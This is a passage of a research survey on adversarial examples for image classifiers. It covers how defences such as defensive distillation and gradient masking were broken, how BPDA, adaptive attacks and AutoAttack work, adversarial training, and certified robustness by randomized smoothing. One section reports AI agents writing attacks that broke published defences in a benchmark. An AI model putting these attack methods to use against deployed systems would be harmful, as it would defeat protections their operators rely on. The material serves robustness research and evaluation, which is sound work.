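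Engstrom and his co-authors accepted both results. They had meant to claim only that many, not all, adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing bugs from networks would therefore not be enough. They also pointed out that Nakkiran had removed transfer and useful learning together, which supports their account of transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls blind spots specific to one set of network weights "adversarial bugs".

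### How much of image space a network calls a cat

In March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues looked beyond images that are close to photographs. They define a network's perceptual manifold for cats as the set of images that it classifies as a cat with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat" until it passes 90%, resetting any pixel value that leaves the permitted range. With an ordinary network, the resulting images still look like noise.

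They measured how many dimensions the samples occupy with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²),

where the λ's are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples varied equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio would be k. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. For photographs of a single class it was about 10. A second measure, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The same team studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that a meaningless string of letters had a region with as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom".

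Both sides of this comparison need some caution. The samples start as noise, which varies in every direction, and they keep most of that variation because an ordinary network classifies noise as a cat after a small change. The figure for photographs covers only a collection of photographs, but people would also recognise cats in drawings and in photographs with added noise, so the set of everything a person would call a cat is larger.

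The proposed link with adversarial examples is that a set with more dimensions fills more of the space and so lies closer to any given image. Salvatore's team worked this out for an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when squared, and each missing dimension adds that much. The second term is the distance left in the other directions if the ellipsoid doesn't reach far enough. For D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term alone is about 509, almost the same as the 512 between two random images. When the team simulated ellipsoids with all 3,072 dimensions and roughly the volume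 of the network's region, the squared distance fell to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows at most 1.74. The calculation explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

The researchers then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. As robust accuracy rose, the regions had fewer dimensions and lay further from random noise. In the most robust networks, their participation ratio was about 250. Only the regions with the fewest dimensions gave recognisable images. One robust network produced a plausible horse, dog and deer from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A less robust network, with 43.21% robust accuracy, produced noise for every class.

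Salvatore and colleagues conclude that high dimension causes adversarial examples and that robustness requires reducing it, but the results from the 18 networks show only that the two are correlated. Adversarial training could separately lower the dimension and improve robustness. The fixed 90% confidence threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, so the threshold selects more extreme images from them than from ordinary networks. A better test of the cause would be to train networks to have a lower dimension, without training them on attacks, and see whether robustness improved. None of the 18 networks was trained this way.

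### A network that uses only part of the evidence

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, also attribute adversarial fragility to the network. They proved that a network's robustness can be as low as 1/√d of the best possible, where d is the input dimension. The basic theorem, first set out by Gao and colleagues (2024), concerns d training points, each with a different label. Each point is a list of d random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The network must fit the points exactly, outputting 1 for a point's own label and 0 for every other label.

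Any two of these points are about √(2d) apart. A classifier that picks the nearest training point can therefore withstand any perturbation up to half that length, or about 39 when d is 3,072. In the linear case used for the proof, the output for one label has to be zero at all the other d − 1 points, so it can depend only on the single direction perpendicular to them. The label's own point typically has a component of about 1 in that direction, out of a total length of about 55. The attacker has to change only this component and a similarly small one for the rival label. By the formula in the proof, the perturbation typically has a length of 2, whatever the dimension.

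Gao's group uses this result to argue against the linear explanation. The nearest-point classifier has the same √d gap between random noise and the best attack, so that gap doesn't distinguish a fragile classifier from a robust one.

The theorem assumes that the points have no structure, that there is one per class, and that the outputs fit exactly, which is far from the case with photographs. Later theorems in the same work allow more layers, non-linear networks and many more points, under other assumptions about the weights and data. The team also reports that experiments with trained networks, including ImageNet networks, match the theory well. But nobody knows the best possible classifier for real photographs, so nobody can measure how far a network falls short of it. The theorem shows that a gap of √d can occur, but not how often it does.

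Gao and colleagues also reject the idea that fragility comes from the data. They cite *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) as evidence that even networks trained on "robust" features are highly fragile under stronger attacks. In their theorem, the remainder that the network uses is part of the robust evidence, and the network is fragile because it ignores the rest of that evidence. If that also holds for photographs, removing non-robust features from the data would discard information that a robust classifier needs.

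### What the same perturbations do to people

If networks and people shared no sensitivity to these patterns, perturbations made for networks should affect people no more than random marks do. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people images for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32 brightness levels and were made using ten networks fitted with a layer that imitates the eye's blurring. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but broke its match with the image.

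People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points for this design in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They acknowledge that some perturbations may simply have covered important parts of the object.

Their later experiments avoided this problem and set no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph, each pushed towards a different wrong class, and were asked, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. When the changes were only two brightness levels, people chose the version that matched the networks' classifications 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network not used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was statistically reliable and grew with the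 size of the perturbation, but it was small and appeared in a forced choice. People made few errors when asked to classify single altered images.

Psychologists disagree about how much such agreement between people and machines means. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports that people can often anticipate which label a machine will give an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović and colleagues, 2020) found weak agreement, which fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Many of those images had obvious alterations, so the dispute is less relevant to the two-level perturbations.

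Perturbations from adversarially trained networks affect people much more strongly than those from ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, had people view altered photographs for 200 milliseconds and choose among nine kinds of animal. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers did not match the original animal. When the researchers targeted a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. With the same budget, perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

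Spread evenly, that budget changes each of the 150,528 numbers by about 20 brightness levels, roughly five times the usual ImageNet limit, so people could see the changes. People also needed a perturbation about twice as large as the robust networks did for the same disruption. Yet the contrast with the ordinary network fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which an attack on an ordinary network can succeed by changing faint patterns that people hardly use, while an attack on a robust network has to change features that people use too. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes the same effect within the standard 8/255 budget, where the defended model classified an altered image of a house as a road and people also saw a road.

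*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used an image generator to make natural-looking pictures near networks' decision boundaries, and found that people disagreed with one another about how to classify them.

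## CIFAR-10: broken defences and adversarial training

CIFAR-10, with its usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, is the most common test for defended image classifiers. From 2016 to 2020, researchers broke dozens of published defences, many of them on this dataset. Most of these defences made the attack algorithm fail without moving the decision boundary much. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, is the main exception. It has raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 44% to nearly 74%, but it lowers accuracy on clean images.

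### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that relies on a setting called the temperature. The last step of a network turns its class scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …).

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation has four steps:

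1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Replace the labels of the training images with that network's probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the new labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

In their tests, this stopped almost every attack, because the gradients that the attacker needs shrank by a factor of 10³⁰. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

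The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why the attacks had failed. Step 3 divides the scores by 100, so the second network learns scores about 100 times as large to compensate. At a temperature of 1, the scores are no longer divided. Suppose there are two classes and an ordinary network scores "cat" 5 points above "dog". The probability of "dog" is then about 0.7%, and the gradient of the loss is proportional to it. In the second network, the lead is about 500 points and the probability about 10⁻²¹⁷. The usual 32-bit number format can't store anything that small, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But the boundary between the classes is where the two scores are equal, so multiplying both by 100 doesn't move it.

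Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 again before computing the gradient and made two other small changes to the attack. The modified attack turned 96.4% of MNIST digits into a digit of the attacker's choice, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of digits and needed 45 pixels. Distillation also gave hardly any protection against their later attack, which uses the scores directly. For an average target class, the largest change to any pixel value was 0.023, or about six brightness steps, compared with 0.013 for an undistilled network. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

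### Three ways to hide a gradient

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a network gives an attacker no useful gradient even though adversarial examples exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for gradient masking in all nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof and were accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the team broke six completely and one partly. They tested four of the seven on CIFAR-10, where the defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

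The seven defences hid gradients in three ways, and each has a remedy:

- Some include a step with no useful gradient. A filter that rounds every pixel to a few levels, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the image through the real filter but treats the filter as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. This works because the filter's output is close to its input. The team called the general method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.
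- Some change the image or the network at random each time, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some process the image repeatedly before classifying it. The gradient has to pass through every repetition and may shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of another variable, so that the search no longer passes through the loop.

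BPDA has to use the real filter when it computes the network's output. When the researchers used the smooth substitute for this step too, the attack failed completely or became many times less effective.

Athalye and his co-authors also listed checks for hidden gradients. A many-step attack should beat a one-step attack, and an attacker who knows the network should beat one who doesn't. Random sampling shouldn't find errors that a gradient attack misses. Allowing larger changes to the image should make attacks more successful, and allowing unlimited changes should make them always succeed, because the attacker can then replace the image with a different one. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably stuck.

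The two defences without hidden gradients both used adversarial training. The version by Mądry's group kept 47% accuracy when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, as its developers had claimed. The other kept 15% when attacks could change values by half as much.

### Adaptive attacks

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with a test against an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke them all without new techniques, although most had passed such a test. Many defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

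To build an adaptive attack, Tramèr's group first read the description and code of a defence and guessed which part made it resist attacks. They then wrote a loss function aimed at that part, tried to optimise it, and revised it when the attack got stuck. Their attacks were usually simpler than the defenders' own. The loss also has to be consistent, meaning that a higher value always indicates a more successful attack. Several defenders had used a loss that could reach its maximum while the classifier still gave the right answer, so even a perfect search could fail.

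Some of the thirteen defences try to detect and reject adversarial examples. An attacker can get past many such detectors by choosing a normal photograph from another class and altering the target image until one of the network's inner layers produces nearly the same output for both. A detector that examines that layer then has little information to distinguish the altered image from the normal photograph.

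Another defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image keep changing which outputs are kept, so the gradient is useless to an attacker. The defence's announced robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 7.40%. Tramèr's group reduced the robust accuracy of a different network with the same defence to 0.16%, according to RobustBench. For losses that are hard to differentiate, the group recommends attacks that use only the classifier's outputs.

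Several teams had combined their defence with adversarial training, expecting the combination to be stronger. Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the new component stops the training attack from finding adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them.

### AutoAttack

Few research teams have the time or the incentive to design a good attack against their own defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks on every defence and has no settings to adjust.

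Two of the four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically. Each starts with steps twice as large as the perturbation budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result hasn't improved, and then continues from the best point found. The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth makes random changes to square patches and uses only the network's scores, so a hidden gradient doesn't affect it.

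The first two attacks differ in their loss. One uses the ordinary training loss, which was the loss that defensive distillation had flattened. The other uses a new loss, of which the basic form is

−(score of the true class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the true class scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 2, this gives −3/8. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the value unchanged, so inflating the scores is not enough to mask the gradient. The value becomes positive as soon as another class scores higher than the true one.

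Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had published, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They recommend it as a minimum test for any new defence. But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so it can't be tailored to each defence, and Tramèr's group concluded in the same year that such adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

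### AI agents that write the attack

One way to test that conclusion is to have AI agents read about a defence and write an attack for it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave agents a description of each defence and its code, and asked them for a program that produces adversarial images. The benchmark scores each attack automatically by measuring the classifier's accuracy on those images.

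The benchmark has two parts. For the first, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 research papers and found 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, but they got 51 implementations from 46 papers working. The second part has 24 defences from a Google self-study course. These defences implement published ideas in code written to be easy to analyse.

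The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real defences. Success on the exercises poorly predicted success on research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises, 75% and 79%, but 13% and 30% of the real defences.

Some of these defences already had published attacks, which the models could have seen in training. However, giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not much improve its results in an early version of the study. Attacks that use no gradients also break some of the defences, so a success doesn't always show that the agent understood the defence. Even so, 37% is far from zero, so Tramèr's conclusion now has exceptions. These figures are for models from mid-2025, and current models would probably do better.

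### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights w that minimise the average loss J on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

minimise over w: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of J(w, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

The attacker solves the inner problem and the designer solves the outer one. Mądry and colleagues based their method on this formula because it requires the network to resist every perturbation within the budget, whereas earlier methods had aimed to resist particular attacks.

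For a linear classifier with labels +1 and −1, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The attacker can lower the score of the true class by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), so training has to increase

y · s(x) − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

If a feature averages +0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, and the attacker can shift it by ε = 0.03, putting any weight on it lets the attacker lower the correct class's score by more than the feature raises it on average. Adversarial training therefore discourages the classifier from using the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in ordinary networks.

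For a deep network the inner problem has no exact solution, and projected gradient descent stands in for the attacker. With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues used, one round goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 images with their labels.
2. Add a random perturbation within 8/255 to each image.
3. Keep the weights fixed and run ten steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 2/255.
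4. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their original labels.
5. Change the weights slightly to reduce that loss.
6. Start again with new images. The old perturbations are out of date because the weights have changed.

With ten attack steps, each round takes about nine times as much computation as a round of ordinary training. Faster versions take fewer steps, often just one, but the network may then suddenly learn to resist the weak attack while losing its robustness to stronger ones, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that failed this way in about half its runs. With an added safeguard, the method avoided the failure in all four runs and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on ResNet-18, a fairly small network. Under another strong attack, it came within 0.1 points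 of a multi-step method.

### Balancing the two kinds of error

A network fails a robustness test on an image if it misclassifies the unaltered image, or if it classifies that image correctly but changes its answer under attack. The leaderboard's entry for the 2018 method of Mądry's group has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. Of its 55.96% robust error, 12.86 points are mistakes on unaltered images and 43.10 points are correct answers that an attacker can change.

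In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues used this division in a method called TRADES, which minimises

J(w, x, y) + β · (the largest change in the network's class probabilities within the budget).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second compares the network's output for the attacked image with its output for the original, without using the true label. A larger β gives more weight to stability but usually lowers clean accuracy. Bartoldson's group set it to 5.

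The TRADES entry on the leaderboard uses the same network design as the 2018 entry and has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy. Ordinary mistakes rose to 15.08 points, but overturned answers fell to 31.84. (The developers trained it for a budget of 7.9/255, a negligible difference.)

### Why robust training needs more data

In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. They studied a problem with two classes and d features. Each feature has a mean of magnitude about 1, with opposite signs in the two classes, plus random noise whose standard deviation can grow in proportion to d^(1/4). One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one can take about √d examples, or slightly fewer, since the proven lower bound is √d divided by a logarithm.

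A rough calculation shows where √d comes from. The simplest classifier uses the one training example as its list of weights. Each weight is then the true average, about 1, plus noise of size d^(1/4). On a new input, the true averages contribute about d to the score, and the noise contributes a similar amount because most of its d parts cancel out. If the constant in front of the noise is small enough, the classifier is nearly always right. An attacker can move every feature against the sign of its weight, so that the changes all add up. This shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, or about ε · d · d^(1/4), which in high dimensions is much more than d. Averaging N examples reduces the noise in each weight by a factor of √N, so about √d examples bring it down to the size of the true averages. The attacker's effect is then about ε · d, which the classifier can withstand if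 ε is small.

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, √d is about 55, and for an ImageNet photograph it is about 388. The theorem gives only a rate of growth, and photographs don't follow bell curves, so these figures don't estimate how many more photographs a network needs. The extra examples don't all need labels, however. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Alignment* that, in the same model, about √d unlabelled examples can close the gap if a classifier trained on the labelled examples guesses their labels.

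CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers have used image generators to make more. The next table lists four leaderboard entries that all use the WideResNet-70-16 network design.

| Entry | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
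| 2023 | 50 million, from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training methods also differ in other ways, so the images may not account for the whole improvement. Still, the 2023 entry beats the third entry with half as many images, which suggests that quality matters as well as quantity. Bartoldson's group confirmed this with seven sets of generated images of different quality. They also trained one network only on generated images, and it reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

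### The leaderboard, and why one entry fell

On the RobustBench page archived in April 2026, an ordinarily trained network has 0% robust accuracy. Bartoldson's largest network has the highest robust accuracy that no further attack had lowered, at 73.71%. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and was trained with 300 million generated images.

Another entry, MeanSparse, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but ranks second. It adds an operation to the hidden layers of Bartoldson's finished network that replaces values close to their average with the average. This is meant to block the small variations that an attacker exploits. But within the blocked range the operation's output is constant, so its gradient is zero. When evaluators used BPDA to get around this, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. The entire apparent gain of 1.57 points came from weakening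 the attack.

The same thing happened when the developers added MeanSparse to another network. The addition raised that network's score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack lowered it to 68.94%. A defence built on a differential equation fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%, when evaluators reused perturbations made for the network underneath it. AutoAttack predates all three entries, so their developers could have unintentionally designed methods that defeat it. In such cases, RobustBench lists and ranks entries by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

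The page has no entry from after 2024, and Bunzel found none in July 2026 either. Work on defences continues, but several 2026 studies use much smaller networks, which take little compute to train and can't match the leading entry.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more images would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the results with a formula of the kind that developers of language models use:

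loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited, and it depends on the quality of the images.

According to the fitted formula, the number of weights (N) and the number of training images (D) should grow at nearly the same rate when the images are good, so ten times the computing power should go towards roughly three times as many weights and three times as many images. The previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was therefore too large for its training set. A network with 79 million weights beat it by about one point with the same amount of training computation.

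The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited generated images as good as real ones. Bartoldson's group estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors from 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the current leader. The group concluded that better training methods and network designs would be needed.

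Their estimate of human accuracy on the attacked images, 90.46%, is close to this ceiling. Participants scored about 25 points higher on average on the unaltered versions of the difficult images, so the perturbations had made those images harder to recognise. When the researchers removed the 727 images that no longer clearly showed their original object, the human estimate rose to 96.46% and the network's score rose to 79.49%, still 17 points lower.

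The agreement between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The ceiling is extrapolated far beyond any experiment and assumes one family of networks and one training method, so a new method could have a different ceiling. The human figure comes from people viewing images designed to fool a network. If an attacker could compute perturbations against human vision, they might cause more errors within the same size limit, and human robust accuracy would then be below 90%.

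### The cost in clean accuracy

Developers of defended networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy of an undefended network. Bunzel's comparison adds that figure for 186 models on four benchmarks. The last two columns give the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the best undefended model and with an undefended model of the same or similar design.

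| Benchmark and budget | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Loss against the best model | Loss against a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.5 | 17.5 |

CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, with a tenth as many training images per class. The greater loss of accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-100 fits the theory that robust learning needs more data, although the classes are also harder to tell apart.

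The last column is the fairest measure of how much a defence reduces accuracy, but about half of its comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points, while the loss on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget rises slightly to 7.9.

These averages also include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under the 8/255 budget average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. The current leader is only about one point below the ordinary network on the leaderboard, but this comparison favours the leader, which is much larger and had hundreds of millions of extra training images that might have helped an ordinary network too. Defences still tend to lower clean accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which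 presents an add-on for defended networks, reports a modest loss and describes it as a common trade-off.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which no training method can avoid the trade-off. The labels are +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also 3,072 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.054 times the label. The average of the weak features has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.108 can make the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label.

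Suppose a classifier gets 99% of each class right without an attack. Among inputs labelled −1, 5% have a misleading strong feature of +1. The classifier gets at most a fifth of these wrong, because its error rate on the class is only 1%. The attacker then alters inputs labelled +1 whose strong feature is also +1. These become indistinguishable from the misleading inputs labelled −1, so the classifier predicts −1 for at least four fifths of them. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. More data can't raise the 19% limit, because it applies even to someone who knows the exact probabilities.

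It is harder to say how closely photographs resemble this problem. They contain useful patterns that an attacker can reverse, as the experiments with mislabelled images showed. Yet between 2020 and 2023, clean accuracy rose by eight points and robust accuracy by more than thirteen across the four WideResNet-70-16 entries. Both could not have risen together if the trade-off on CIFAR-10 had been entirely inherent and those networks had already reached its limit. Much of the early loss of accuracy must have come from too little data and imperfect training.

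Part of the remaining loss in accuracy may come from the definition of robustness. Adversarial training requires the network to give the same answer for every perturbation within the budget, even when the perturbation changes what the image shows. Bartoldson's group found early signs that attacks used in training, like those used in testing, produce such images, so a network trained on them would learn some wrong labels.

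Wang and colleagues suggest another avoidable cause. They trained a small network adversarially on CIFAR-10 and identified the training images whose classification an attacker could change with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Using much weaker perturbations on these images during training improved the network's clean accuracy and hardly affected its robustness. Weaker perturbations on the other images made the network much less robust. Full-strength attacks on images near the decision boundary therefore seem to complicate the boundary while adding little robustness. Researchers had disagreed about whether to give these images more or less weight in training. Wang's group used the finding to build a method that balanced clean and robust accuracy better than 14 recent methods, though only on small and medium-sized networks.

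A designer can also combine an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, so that neither has to be both accurate and robust. Two entries on the leaderboard do this. They reach 95.19% and 95.23% clean accuracy, the highest among the most robust entries, with 69.71% and 68.06% robust accuracy. Compared with the leader, they are about 1.5 points more accurate on normal photographs and four to six points less accurate under attack.

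## Noise with a guarantee: certified classification of photographs

A certificate proves that a classifier's answer will not change under any perturbation up to a stated size. No attack can overturn that proof, whereas a better attack may still lower the robust accuracy of the networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. In 2019 nobody could produce such a proof directly for a network large enough to classify ImageNet photographs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided this problem by adding random noise to a photograph many times and taking the network's most frequent answer. Others had already proposed this method, called randomised smoothing, but with weaker guarantees.

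### A vote over noisy copies

The method starts with any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g gives the answer that f gives most often when every number in the image x receives independent noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ:

g(x) = the class c for which f(x + noise) = c is most probable.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

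1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the photograph and note the most frequent class, A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A. (Reusing the first 100 would favour A, since they selected it.)
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the true probability of A, using a method that gives too high a value at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If p is above one half, return A together with the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

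As before, Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance R of the original. A more general formula also uses an upper bound q on the probability of the runner-up class:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

The procedure sets q to 1 − p, the largest value it could have, which gives the simpler formula.

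Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network classifies 95,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph as "panda". The lower bound p is then 94.8%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.62 and the radius R is 0.81. For a photograph of 150,528 numbers, the noise typically has a length of 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194. The network therefore has to recognise the panda under noise about 240 times as long as the largest change the certificate covers.

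### Why the base classifier doesn't matter

The theorem assumes nothing about f except its share of votes, so the proof is based on the worst classifier that could have produced that share. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ shifts all the noisy copies by δ, and the worst classifier is the one that loses the most votes for A under that shift.

That classifier should give the wrong answer at points that are rare in the original cloud but common in the shifted one. For bell-curve noise, the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and answers A on the near side. It gets a share p of the original votes if the boundary lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the photograph. After the shift, its share of votes for A is

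Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹ and ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation. This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than R. In the panda example, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves at least 73% of the votes with "panda", whatever the network looks like.

The flat-boundary classifier also shows that the formula can't be improved without further information, because a slightly longer perturbation would change its prediction. A real network may be more robust than its certificate guarantees.

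### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Ordinary networks do badly on noisy images, so Cohen's group trained theirs on such images. A larger σ allows larger radii but hides more of the photograph. The smoothed network classified 67% of unaltered photographs correctly with σ at 0.25, but only 44% with σ at 1.

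*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids this retraining by denoising each noisy copy before passing it to an existing classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier. But the early denoisers were weak, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was only 33%. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced them with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, and trained nothing new. They used a single denoising step because repeated steps add fresh noise and can introduce false details. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%, 14 points above the previous best.

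Later work adapts the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, 2024) leaves badly reconstructed images out of this training and updates only about 1% of the classifier's parameters. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) searches for noise that makes the denoised image especially hard to classify, and trains on the resulting images. The next table compares certified accuracies on ImageNet.

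| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best result before the diffusion denoiser | Carlini and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 39.8% | 38.1% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% | 29% |

The last column is based on only 100 photographs, so each figure could easily be off by nine points. In the same tests, a fine-tuned version of the 2022 method came within one to seven photographs of the new one at every radius. The improvement over the 2019 results is much larger than this uncertainty, but the ranking of the recent methods is not settled.

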